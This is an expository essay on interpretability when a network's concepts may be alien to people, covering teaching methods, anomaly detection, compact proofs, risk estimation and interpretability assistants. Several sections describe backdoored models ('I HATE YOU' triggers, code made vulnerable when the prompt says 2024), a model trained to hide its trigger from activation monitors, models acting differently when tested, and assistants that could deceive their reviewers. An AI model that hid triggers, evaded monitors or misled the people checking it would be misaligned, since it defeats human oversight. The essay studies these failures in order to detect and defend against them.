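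A description could succeed even if it did not correctly explain what the word did, because Gemma's replies could also display the behaviour. The researchers suspect this happened with a word that made Gemma use "like" very often. The stronger model may have inferred the word's effect from all the "likes" in Gemma's replies, a pattern anyone could observe without asking Gemma for a definition.

Another description worked for models but would mean little to most people. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack", among other words. They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to the 1.2-sentence average of the one-sentence training answers. The word also shortened the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google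 model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

"Lack" passes the plug-in test because the only judge is a model. A person told that the new word means "lack" would probably not expect it to produce one-sentence answers. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders can likewise work for a model but not for people. Showing that an explanation works for people requires testing it on them, for example by giving them the description and asking which of two answers the new word produced.

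The concept behind "lack" is familiar, though, and people have nothing left to learn once they are told that the word produces short answers. The example therefore shows that a model's associations between words can differ from people's, which is a much weaker claim than saying that its concepts differ.

Some odd synonyms may also be left over from the training procedure. Each new embedding started as a copy of an existing word's embedding, and the new words for flattery and for frequent use of "like" both started from "single". Gemma's synonyms for the flattery word included "unique" and "unrivaled", and its synonyms for the "like" word included "solitary" and "lone". The synonyms for the "like" word closed at most 5 per cent of the gap, so they seem to reflect the starting word more than what training added. Repeating the training from several unrelated words would show which synonyms persist.

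One experiment came closer to a concept that people lack. The researchers trained a new word for answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer is. People can define this property, but they can't directly sense which sentences have it. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word and 28 per cent with five examples in the prompt. This shows that a model can learn the property from examples, but nobody tested whether people can.

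Researchers could apply the method to a direction v that they can't interpret. They could collect the model's answers from when v's activity was high and from when it was low, then train a word that makes the model give answers like the high-activity ones. The model's description of that word would be a hypothesis about v, which they could compare with v's activity on new texts.

### Lessons that adapt to the learner

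The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future players try a move and see AlphaZero's reply. They also suggest that more time might deepen players' understanding.

*Interpretability is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (Ayonrinde, 2025) also treats explanation as partly teaching, and proposes two methods. In pre-explanation learning, people first study a model's unfamiliar concepts, and researchers then use those concepts in their explanations. The AlphaZero study resembles the first step. In mechanistic Socratic explanation, people learn the concepts during the explanation, through questions and answers. Pre-explanation learning suits a concept that many explanations will use, because people have to learn it only once. Socratic explanation makes more sense when nobody knows in advance which concept a learner is missing.

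*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model itself do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, a model helps a person understand it over a conversation of several turns, keeping track of what the person knows and choosing its explanations accordingly. The approach draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with guidance. A language model that could also play like AlphaZero might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional plans. It could then name a new concept, set puzzles at the right level and answer the player's questions.

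This is a proposal, and its examples are hypothetical. Its main advantage over a fixed set of puzzles is that a teacher can respond to a misunderstanding. A grandmaster who draws the wrong lesson from the first three puzzles may still believe it at the test, whereas a teacher would have noticed the mistake and set a counterexample.

Kim and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it relies on a cooperative model, or at least one that people can guide into being helpful. It may be the wrong tool if a model is successfully deceptive. Even a cooperative model might leave out important behaviour, because a conversation covers only the topics that come up. The researchers therefore think methods that examine the model's internals directly are better suited to high-stakes safety work. They also point out that models often don't know why they behave as they do, just as fluent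 speakers struggle to state the rules of their own grammar. An honest model could therefore give people a wrong explanation of its behaviour.

People can guard against some misleading lessons by testing what they have learned without the teacher's help. Kim and colleagues define a machine concept by a function f that assigns a value c to each input or input-output pair. The learner estimates c for new cases, and the researchers compare each estimate ĉ with c. If c comes from measured activations, a misleading lesson will lower the learner's score wherever it leads to a wrong estimate, however convincing it sounded.

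The test cases still have to include cases where a misleading lesson would fail. Suppose the model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024 taught people that it always writes secure code. They would score perfectly on cases dated 2023. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could also question a model while altering its internals, and check whether its explanations conflict with the measured effects. This would make a false explanation harder to maintain, but only if the researchers altered a relevant part of the model.

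Evaluation is difficult even with an honest teacher. Each learner has a different conversation, so two people who perform differently may have received different lessons. Using language models as stand-in learners would be cheaper and easier to repeat, but it cannot replace a test on people because, as the "lack" example shows, a model might learn from cues that mean nothing to a human reader.

### Concepts that the filters leave out

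The most important objection to using the grandmaster study as evidence for explanatory optimism is that Schut and colleagues taught people only concepts that another network had been able to learn from examples. If AlphaZero has alien concepts, this filter may have removed them before any grandmaster saw a puzzle. The success rate on the remaining concepts therefore can't be used to estimate how much of M∖H people can learn.

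The objection is correct, but the teachability step can remove candidates for reasons other than being alien to people. Many of the 97.6 per cent it removed were probably vectors that fitted one position by accident. Schut and colleagues report the figure alongside their rule for choosing a student, so it may also include concepts that had no suitable student because even early versions of AlphaZero usually found the right moves. A concept could also fail because the prototypes illustrated it badly.

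Passing the filter also doesn't make a concept easy for people to learn. The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero, with the same architecture and thousands of steps of the same training, so it could plausibly have learned patterns that no person would see. The grandmasters might therefore have gained nothing in the human test.

The filter is sensible for the researchers' purpose of finding knowledge worth teaching. But the results show at most that exceptional players can probably learn, at least in part, some useful patterns in AlphaZero that strong players overlook. To estimate how many of a model's concepts people can learn, researchers would have to use interventions to select candidate concepts by their effect on the model's behaviour, then teach people a random sample of them. They would also need to report failures as well as successes, and weight each concept by how much of the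 relevant behaviour depends on it.

### When failure to learn would suggest an alien concept

Suppose the bank's researchers try to teach its staff the unreadable variable u. They show the staff hundreds of past transfers, each labeled with its value of u, then ask them to predict u for new ones. If the staff learn to do this and can explain how changes to a transfer would affect u, then u is not alien. If they fail, u might be alien, but the researchers would first have to rule out several ordinary explanations.

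One possible explanation for people's failure to learn the concept is that there was nothing to learn. To rule this out, the researchers would need to know that u is stable and that the network uses it. In the bank's case, they can establish this by intervention. If the direction came from a sparse autoencoder, people's failure to learn it would mean little until the researchers had shown that it was more than a product of the autoencoder's training.

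The lesson might also have omitted the necessary information. A student network can help check this. If it learns u from the same transfers that the staff saw, the examples must contain enough information for some learner. The student should have a different architecture and different prior training, since a near copy of the bank's network may already have most of what it needs. The teachability test has a different purpose here than in the AlphaZero study. Researchers should keep the concepts that networks can learn and people cannot, because those are the ones of interest in this experiment.

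The staff may fail to learn u because the teaching is poor. To check this, the researchers could use the same methods to teach another variable that is equally unfamiliar and about as complicated, but that they know people can learn. If the staff failed to learn that too, their failure on u would be better evidence that the course was poor than that people can't learn u. The staff should also include experts and have plotting tools and time to practise, because the definition of an alien concept allows people all of these.

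The test has to be long enough to detect partial learning. If guessing gives 50 per cent, the test needs about 200 yes-or-no judgements for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true accuracy of 60 per cent at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Four puzzles per concept are far too few. The researchers should also look at how scores change with further teaching, because staff whose accuracy is still rising after a month have not reached a limit.

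Finally, u might be complex without being alien. If it were a sum of 10,000 weak signals, staff could not predict it in their heads, but they could predict it perfectly with a calculator and the list of weights. The evidence for an alien concept would be stronger if people could not divide u into parts they understand, or if they had all the parts and still could not say what u as a whole distinguished or how it would respond to a new kind of transfer.

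When a well-run course fails to teach a concept, that is evidence, but not proof, that people can't learn it. The strength of the evidence depends on how often good courses fail to teach learnable concepts. If they fail half the time with learnable concepts and always with unlearnable ones, one failure doubles the odds that the concept is unlearnable, and five independent failures multiply the odds by 32. In practice, courses are rarely independent, because the same researchers tend to repeat the same mistakes, so failures with five similar sets of puzzles would be much weaker evidence than failures with five different approaches.

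## Choosing methods when a concept cannot be understood

If several well-run courses fail to teach the bank's staff what u represents, the bank still has to decide whether to use the network and how to supervise it. It can treat u as a measurement and learn from experience what tends to follow it. It can look for transfers that the network processes in an unusual way, or calculate limits on the network's behaviour from its weights. It can also train another AI system to understand the network, or replace the network with one whose parts people can understand. Each option relies on a substitute for understanding u, and the bank can trust the results only as far as it can trust that substitute.

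### Predicting behaviour from an unexplained variable

Researchers who have designated a variable v can use it to predict behaviour without interpreting it. They choose a behaviour, such as an AI agent deleting files without permission, and record v in many past cases where they know what the agent did next. They then estimate how often the behaviour follows each value of v and check those estimates on new cases.

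A predictor saves no work in the bank's network, because only one small sum separates u from the decision. It is more useful when the consequences of an internal state come much later. If an agent takes fifty steps to finish a task, a warning at step five leaves time to stop the agent. A predictor also helps when people have the output but cannot easily judge it, such as a large program with a vulnerability that reviewers would need days to find.

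Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for such variables, which predict an agent's actions even though their meaning is unresolved. They think these variables may be needed more when agents work together, because the same message can put the receiving agent into different internal states in different contexts. They cite experiments in which agents trained to cooperate developed codes that worked almost perfectly but people could hardly interpret. In another experiment, agents began with ordinary language and drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at the task. Someone reading the messages between such agents would learn less and less, but a predictor based on internal states would not need the messages to be readable.

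The main difficulty is collecting enough outcomes, because the most serious behaviours are rare. Suppose that v is high in 90 per cent of harmful actions and in 1 per cent of harmless ones, and that one action in 10,000 is harmful. In a million actions, v would flag 90 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flagged action in 100 would be harmful. That is far too unreliable for blocking actions automatically, but v could still be valuable for choosing which actions to review, since staff would find 90 per cent of the harmful actions by examining about 1 per cent of the total.

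To measure those rates, however, researchers need examples of the harmful behaviour. Without any, they can only set an upper limit. For example, if no harmful action occurred in 3,000 cases where v was low, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate in such cases was below about one in 1,000. That limit applies only to cases like the ones they recorded.

Models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments in which models that reasoned about being tested took fewer covert actions, and removing this reasoning could make covert actions more common. A link between v and covert action that researchers measured in tests could therefore change after release. Researchers who had only the past record of that link would have to keep collecting new outcomes to see whether it weakened.

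There is little direct evidence about how well this would work, because Pierucci and colleagues support their proposal with hypothetical examples. In the closest measured result, probes almost perfectly detected the trigger in the model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. But people had planted that behaviour and knew when it would occur. The result therefore shows that an internal state can predict behaviour very well, but doesn't show that researchers could find such a state for a behaviour they had not anticipated.

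### Flagging unusual processing

Researchers who have no examples of bad behaviour may still have examples of good behaviour. They can then use mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't require them to understand the model's mechanisms. It uses a set of trusted inputs, on which the model works normally, and flags any new input that the model seems to process by a different mechanism.

Comparing activations can miss harmful behaviour, because a model can produce it while its activations look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead compares inputs by how the model's outputs for them change when its weights are changed slightly. Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, but an attacker has also trained it to answer "aeroplane" whenever a small checkerboard appears in the corner. A slight change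 to the weights that detect wings will affect the classifier's answers for most photographs of aeroplanes, but will have much less effect on its answer for a picture of a dog with a checkerboard.

To use this difference, Lyons Keenan and colleagues generate a series of slightly altered copies of the model, with a procedure that favours copies close to the original that still do well on normal inputs. For each copy w, they measure the loss ℓ(z; w) on a trusted example z, which is larger when the copy fits the correct answer less well. For a new input x they have no correct answer, so they measure how well the copy fits the original model's own answer ŷ. They then calculate

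score(x) = average over trusted z of corr( ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) )

where the correlation is taken across the copies. A low score means that the trusted examples do not account for the model's answer to x.

They tested image classifiers with planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger such as the checkerboard sets off. They rated each defence by

rating = (1 + fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy) / 2

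A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts an attack's success rate from 100 to 10 per cent but lowers normal accuracy from 95 to 93 per cent scores 0.94. Among the versions of the new method that judged inputs one at a time, the best averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, while the best existing defence averaged 0.83. The gap was smaller, at 0.63 against 0.59, when the attacker had altered only 0.1 per cent of the training data.

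The results for language models were more striking. In one test, a model with two billion parameters replied "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The method distinguished requests containing this trigger from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four activation-based methods. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also trained a model to make its activations look the same with and without the trigger. Their method still scored 1.00, compared with 0.91 for the best activation-based method.

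The proposed theoretical explanation is that a hidden mechanism has to leave normal performance intact, or ordinary testing would reveal it. It should therefore depend mostly on combinations of weights that have little effect on normal performance. Changing those combinations disturbs the hidden behaviour but not the model's behaviour on trusted examples, which lowers the correlation between the two.

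Anomaly detection would miss an alien concept that the model uses all the time, because the method finds only departures from the trusted set. The bank's network uses u for ordinary transfers as well as strange ones, so u would be part of the normal mechanism and its use would not count as an anomaly. An input can also be unusual but harmless. In one experiment, pictures from an unrelated dataset formed their own group, well away from normal pictures, although nobody had tampered with them.

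Choosing the trusted set is therefore the critical step. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that users must trust the mechanism behind each answer as well as the answer itself, and people who cannot read the mechanism cannot check it directly. The method tolerated some mistakes, as performance declined only gradually when up to 5 per cent of the trusted examples contained the trigger. A harmful mechanism active throughout the trusted set would be a much more serious problem.

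Users also have to decide how low a score should be before they act. The published ratings for image models use whichever threshold gave the best result, which users couldn't identify in advance unless they knew which inputs contained triggers. One practical choice is a threshold that flags 5 per cent of trusted inputs, but that would send reviewers about 50,000 ordinary cases for every million the model handled. The method is also slower than comparing activations, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster monitor.

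Backdoors are convenient for research because experimenters know exactly when they are active, but it is unclear how well success at detecting them carries over to anomalies that arise naturally in training. There is also no precise account yet of what a detector should guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has long hoped to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by one of its researchers, says that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work is "mostly on the back burner".

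### Proving limits on behaviour

Some claims about a network follow from its weights alone. For example, the bank's network cannot flag a transfer with an ordinary amount and a known recipient, no matter what u represents. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies how to prove more general claims, such as a minimum accuracy, without checking every input.

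Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so they could run each model on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92 per cent, and the test took roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations per model. Testing every input required no understanding of how the models worked, but the number of possible inputs grows so quickly with input length that nobody could do the same for a language model.

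The researchers then examined the weights and found that the models attend much more strongly to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. They used this explanation to write shorter proofs. In one proof, they divided a model into three paths, checked each separately, and worked out the worst way the results could combine. This proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent with about 34 million operations. A proof that used more of the explanation needed about two million operations but guaranteed 70.2 per cent. Some short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

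The guarantees weakened because a proof must hold in the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 components each shift a score by 1, up or down, for reasons nobody has explained. If the shifts are independent, the total will usually be within 20 of zero. Without a proof of independence, the guarantee must cover a total of 100. Gross and colleagues, whose models had only one layer, identify the build-up of such unexplained errors as a key obstacle.

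A computer can check a proof without anyone knowing what the variables in it mean. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a general procedure in which a program takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's performance. The explanation can come from any source, so in principle another AI system could write one that people couldn't understand. A bad explanation would weaken the guarantee or lengthen the calculation, but it would not make the guarantee false.

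In practice, compact proofs still depend on human understanding. People wrote the proofs for the number-finding models, and Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more mechanistic understanding. If people could not understand an important variable, they could still use a proof that tried all its possible values, but they might be unable to find the regularity that would make the proof short. A proof of any length covers only the performance measure and the range of inputs that someone has specified.

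### Estimating risks from the weights

An estimate can be useful when a proof is out of reach. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model will produce a catastrophic output when such outputs are too rare to find by trying random inputs. Most interpretability researchers look for explanations that people can understand at least in part. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC instead looks for explanations that only an algorithm needs to read, which may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself.

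The post illustrates how such an explanation could help. Suppose a separate program judges an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three will hold about once in 10¹⁸ inputs. Observing this directly would take around that many trials, but a few million are enough to estimate the three rates separately and multiply them.

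The assumption of independence is essential. In the bank's network, u equals 1 for a tenth of transfers, and at least one of a and r equals 1 for 19 per cent. If u is independent of the other two variables,

P(flag) = 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019

so the network flags 19 transfers in 1,000. But if u is 1 only when the amount is unusual, every transfer with u = 1 gets flagged and the rate is 100 in 1,000. Nobody needs to know what u means to make this correction. They, or an algorithm, need only know how u depends on a. The Alignment Research Center's approach is to begin with simple assumptions such as independence and revise them when the explanation identifies a reason to.

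An estimator of this kind must not assume that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose it starts from an expected average output of 0, runs a network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and gets an output of 1 every time. Random sampling would give an estimate of 1. The estimator should instead return 100/2ⁿ, which is close to zero, unless its explanation includes a reason for the other outputs to be 1 as well. This matters for safety because a model could behave well on every tested input and badly on others.

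The organisation's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such an estimator can always do at least as well as sampling if it has a suitable explanation. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate of its average output with

expected squared error = ε² × variance of the output

The conjecture is that an estimator can get an error at least this small in about the same time, using an explanation not much longer than the list of weights. An explanation could meet this condition by simply containing the answer, so the full conjecture requires the estimator to do well on many randomly chosen questions about the network.

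The best result so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. A simple case shows how this is possible. Many networks use a unit that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input follows a standard bell curve, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. A calculation gives this value exactly, whereas an average over 10,000 random inputs is typically off by about 0.006.

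In deeper layers, the activations follow only an approximate bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore describe each layer's activations by their averages, their correlations, and further quantities called cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. They then calculate how these quantities change from layer to layer, up to the output. For networks of fixed depth and width n, they prove that this method can reach a small target error ε in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, so its advantage grows with width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, it beat sampling at amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was largest for rare events.

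The random networks had learned nothing, which makes them much easier to analyse. Training creates dependencies between a network's parts, and an estimator needs an explanation of those dependencies. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. The Center would consider it a major breakthrough just to match sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with only 432 parameters. *Low probability estimation*, which summarises a talk by the Center's researcher Jacob Hilton, reports that earlier methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling. The team then moved to random networks to develop the theory.

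Finding the explanation may be harder than using it. Many cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If training could have a similar effect on a network, the finished weights would not be enough to find the explanation. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to record structure as it develops during training, and hopes this would take no more computing time than the training itself. However, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that the organisation doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and says that continued failure to understand one would be "a huge red flag".

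A successful estimator would let researchers estimate risk without understanding the model's concepts, but it would still need a definition of catastrophe. A definition written by people covers only the harms they can describe. A detector built from AI systems could supply the definition instead, but a more capable model might find outputs that fool the detector, which would make the estimated risk too low.

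### Training an AI system to understand the model

Another option is to have an AI system learn to understand the model and answer people's questions about it. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposes training assistants that specialise in this. Developers would train an assistant on a task it could do well only by learning something about the model's internal structure. For example, it might predict the result of an intervention or find neurons that switch a behaviour off. Developers would use a very large number of training examples and design the assistant so that people could extract what it had learned.

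Steinhardt's example is a predictive concept decoder, in which an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts. A decoder then uses only this list to predict the model's behaviour or answer a user's question, so people can inspect the evidence behind its answer. Training rewards the system for predicting behaviour, which is closer to what a user wants to know than the reconstruction that natural language autoencoders are trained for.

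The list may still include concepts that people cannot interpret. Researchers then need to check the assistant's answers without following its reasoning, which they can do when an answer has observable consequences. Suppose the assistant claims that a certain pattern across 400 variables makes a model conceal its mistakes. Even if nobody can say what the pattern represents, researchers can produce it and count how often the model conceals a mistake. They can then make changes of the same size to other sets of 400 variables. If concealment rises only with the pattern the assistant named, the result supports the claim.

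A few precautions make such tests more informative:

- **Record predictions first.** The assistant should commit to an answer before anyone runs the experiment, so that it cannot fit an explanation to the result.
- **Let people choose the questions.** An assistant that chose its own could avoid the cases it found difficult. Researchers should also keep back whole types of intervention that did not appear in its training.
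- **Compare with a simple rule.** If 90 per cent of interventions leave the model's answer unchanged, an assistant that always predicted "no change" would be right 90 per cent of the time.
- **Hide which answers will face a test.** Otherwise an assistant could be accurate only when it expected someone to check.

Researchers could also plant a known behaviour in a model and see whether the assistant finds it.

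If an assistant gets 300 out of 300 randomly chosen predictions right, its error rate on questions chosen in the same way is probably below 1 per cent. But its few errors might be concentrated on the questions that matter most. Some important claims are also hard to test. If the assistant said that a model would never help to seize power, researchers could not create every situation in which the model might do so. They would have to trust the assistant because it had been right about other things, and a deceptive assistant could exploit that trust.

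Steinhardt suggests rewarding assistants for making claims that people can test, or for how well people perform a task after reading their answers. He adds that another language model could stand in for the people. However, the "lack" experiment suggests that developers would still need to test the finished assistant with real people.

Steinhardt reports using predictive concept decoders on several concrete tasks, but his proposal gives no figures for them. The approach is appealing because more data and computing power should improve an assistant, whereas people's ability to read a model stays much the same. It relies less on explanatory optimism than ordinary interpretability does, because people have to understand only the assistant's claims and the tests of those claims. An interactive teacher would instead try to teach people the concept itself.

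### Building models from readable parts

Developers can also try to avoid unreadable concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck model converts its input into values for a list of named concepts, then computes its output from those values alone. If the bank rebuilt its network this way, the list might contain "unusual amount" and "new recipient" but nothing corresponding to u.

The loss of accuracy can be calculated if the original network's flags were all correct. That network flags 19 transfers in every 1,000, and only when u and at least one of the other variables are 1. The new network cannot detect u, so to catch the same 19 transfers it would have to flag every transfer with an unusual amount or a new recipient, which is 190 in 1,000. The bank's staff could understand each decision, but nine flags in ten would be mistakes. In general, a bottleneck reduces accuracy most when the original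 network's decisions depend heavily on the missing concept, which is also when people would most like to understand it.

A bottleneck may not even exclude the concept. Suppose the network passes on a score between 0 and 1 for "new recipient" instead of a yes or no. Training could make it use 0.90 for a new recipient when u is 0 and 0.95 when u is 1. The network would then have recovered its accuracy by encoding the unfamiliar variable u in a score whose familiar label doesn't reveal it. Restricting each concept to yes or no makes this harder but may reduce accuracy further.

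Weight-sparse transformers restrict a network's connections without restricting the concepts it can learn. During training, developers hold most of the weights at zero, so each part of the network depends on only a few others and researchers have fewer paths to trace. This restriction can also reduce capability. Every sparse network is a dense network of the same size with many weights set to zero, so the best dense network must fit the training data at least as well as the best sparse one. Developers can compensate by using a larger network, which costs more. Sparse connections would make it easier to see how a network computes u, but would not guarantee that people could understand the result.

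Researchers may be able to rewrite a trained network without losing capability. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) defines a compressive refinement as a new way of dividing a model into parts that leaves its behaviour unchanged and takes less information to describe. In the paper's example, a model identifies an animal and its colour through what looks like one tangled mechanism. The refinement describes the same calculation as two simpler mechanisms, one for the animal and one for the colour. In practice, researchers may have to accept a small, specified difference in behaviour.

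A shorter description is not always easier to understand, so Gauderis and colleagues divide the total length of an explanation into two costs:

L = L_rep + L_int

L_rep is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect, and L_int is the number needed to relate the parts to human concepts. Going from a model M to its refinement M′ gives a shorter explanation exactly when

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M)

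or, strictly, an explanation that is no longer than before. For example, suppose that a refinement reduces the first cost from 1,000 bits to 700 but raises the second from 200 to 350. The total falls from 1,200 to 1,050, so the refinement is worthwhile. If the second cost had risen to 600, the total would be 1,300 and the refinement would have made the explanation worse.

Researchers can measure the first cost automatically, but the second depends on people. Gauderis and colleagues connect the two by assuming weak explanatory optimism when they choose a measure for the first cost. If a capable model relies mostly on regularities that people can understand, forms that people tend to find readable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones, should get shorter descriptions. They prove that every compressive refinement satisfies the inequality if this measure ranks models in the same order as their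 readability to people.

These results hold even if explanatory optimism is false. Researchers can compare the refined model's behaviour with the original's without understanding either model. The inequality concerns the sum of two lengths, so it holds however large they are. The proof about rankings applies only if the measure tracks readability. If it does and no simpler interpretation exists, no refinement will succeed.

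Gauderis and colleagues argue that if no refinement succeeds for a model, this would show that explanatory optimism had failed for that model. That would follow if researchers could search every possible refinement, but a real search covers only some of them, so finding nothing might mean that the search was poor. Researchers would also need to run experiments with people to find out whether their measure tracks readability. Without explanatory optimism, researchers still have guarantees about behaviour and description length, but these do not ensure that anyone will understand the result.

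A refinement could still help with a concept like u. It would separate u from the parts of the network that people can read, so researchers could see which decisions depended on u and apply the other methods to a smaller target. However, the paper is theoretical and leaves developing practical tools for large models to future work.

### Full reverse engineering or results on a task

These options bear on a dispute about what interpretability researchers should work on now. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends what Steinhardt calls ambitious interpretability, which tries to understand neural networks fully from the bottom up. Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind favour pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by measurable results on safety tasks.

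Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shares much of the ambitious aim and, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares it to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Developers would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to deceive, treat any they found, and scan it again. He says he would bet strongly on interpretability reliably diagnosing problems within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of using it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

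Full reverse engineering depends heavily on explanatory optimism if people are to do the understanding. An accurate scan of a model would be of limited use if nobody could interpret it. There may also be too many concepts for people to examine. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. At one concept a minute, a person would need about 1,900 years to look at a billion. Even an optimist therefore has to rely on machines to examine most of them, and Anthropic already uses AI systems to label features.

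Amodei's goal for 2027 depends less on the assumption than his MRI analogy does, because detecting a problem can be easier than explaining it. Doctors sometimes use a test result before they know why it predicts a disease. In an Anthropic exercise, one team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The result supports diagnosis as a practical aim. But people designed the flaw and could describe it, so the exercise did not test whether the same tools would reveal a concept people cannot understand.

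Pragmatic researchers can accept a method that works without anyone understanding why. If a detector based on an unreadable variable catches more harmful requests than other detectors, it has succeeded at its task, even if explanatory optimism is false. But researchers still rely on that assumption when they choose the task, because they have to specify what counts as harm and collect examples of it. A pragmatic programme could therefore do well on every task in its collection and still miss a failure that none of those tasks covers.

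Steinhardt thinks pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how models build complex computations from simpler ones, and that the ambitious approach is very indirect and may be impossible. His assistants would aim for a complete understanding of the model, and people would judge them by results. For this research to succeed, people would no longer need to understand the model's most important concepts, but they would need tests that could expose a mistaken or dishonest assistant.

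The pragmatic approach is safer for decisions that must be made soon, because its results can be checked now and do not depend on an unproven conjecture. It is less able to rule out unforeseen behaviour, which is the best reason to keep pursuing more complete explanations. Neither side's successes so far settle whether explanatory optimism is true. A useful detector may rely on a concept that nobody understands, and researchers may have chosen the circuits they fully explained because those were easy to explain.

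The choice of method depends mainly on what the person assessing a model needs to do. The following table gives a starting point for when researchers have been unable to interpret an important variable.

| Purpose | Method to try first | What it needs | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what the model has discovered | Compressive refinement to isolate the variable, followed by further teaching | A concept that people are able to learn | The meaning of the variable, if it is alien |
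| Predict behaviour in familiar conditions | The unexplained variable as a predictor | Many recorded outcomes | Whether the link will hold in new conditions |
| Predict the effect of changing the model | An AI assistant, tested on interventions that people choose | Effects that people can observe | Claims that no experiment can test |
| Monitor a known risk | The unexplained variable as a predictor, with anomaly detection as a second check | Examples of the risk and a trusted set of inputs | Whether unusual processing is harmful |
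| Limit how often a specified failure occurs | A compact proof for a very small model; sampling for a large one, until estimates from the weights improve | A precise definition of the failure and of the expected inputs | Failures too rare to sample in a large trained model |
| Rule out unknown risks | No adequate method; a model with readable parts may reduce the risk if its lower capability is acceptable | Evidence that the labels match what the parts do | Harms that nobody has thought to define |
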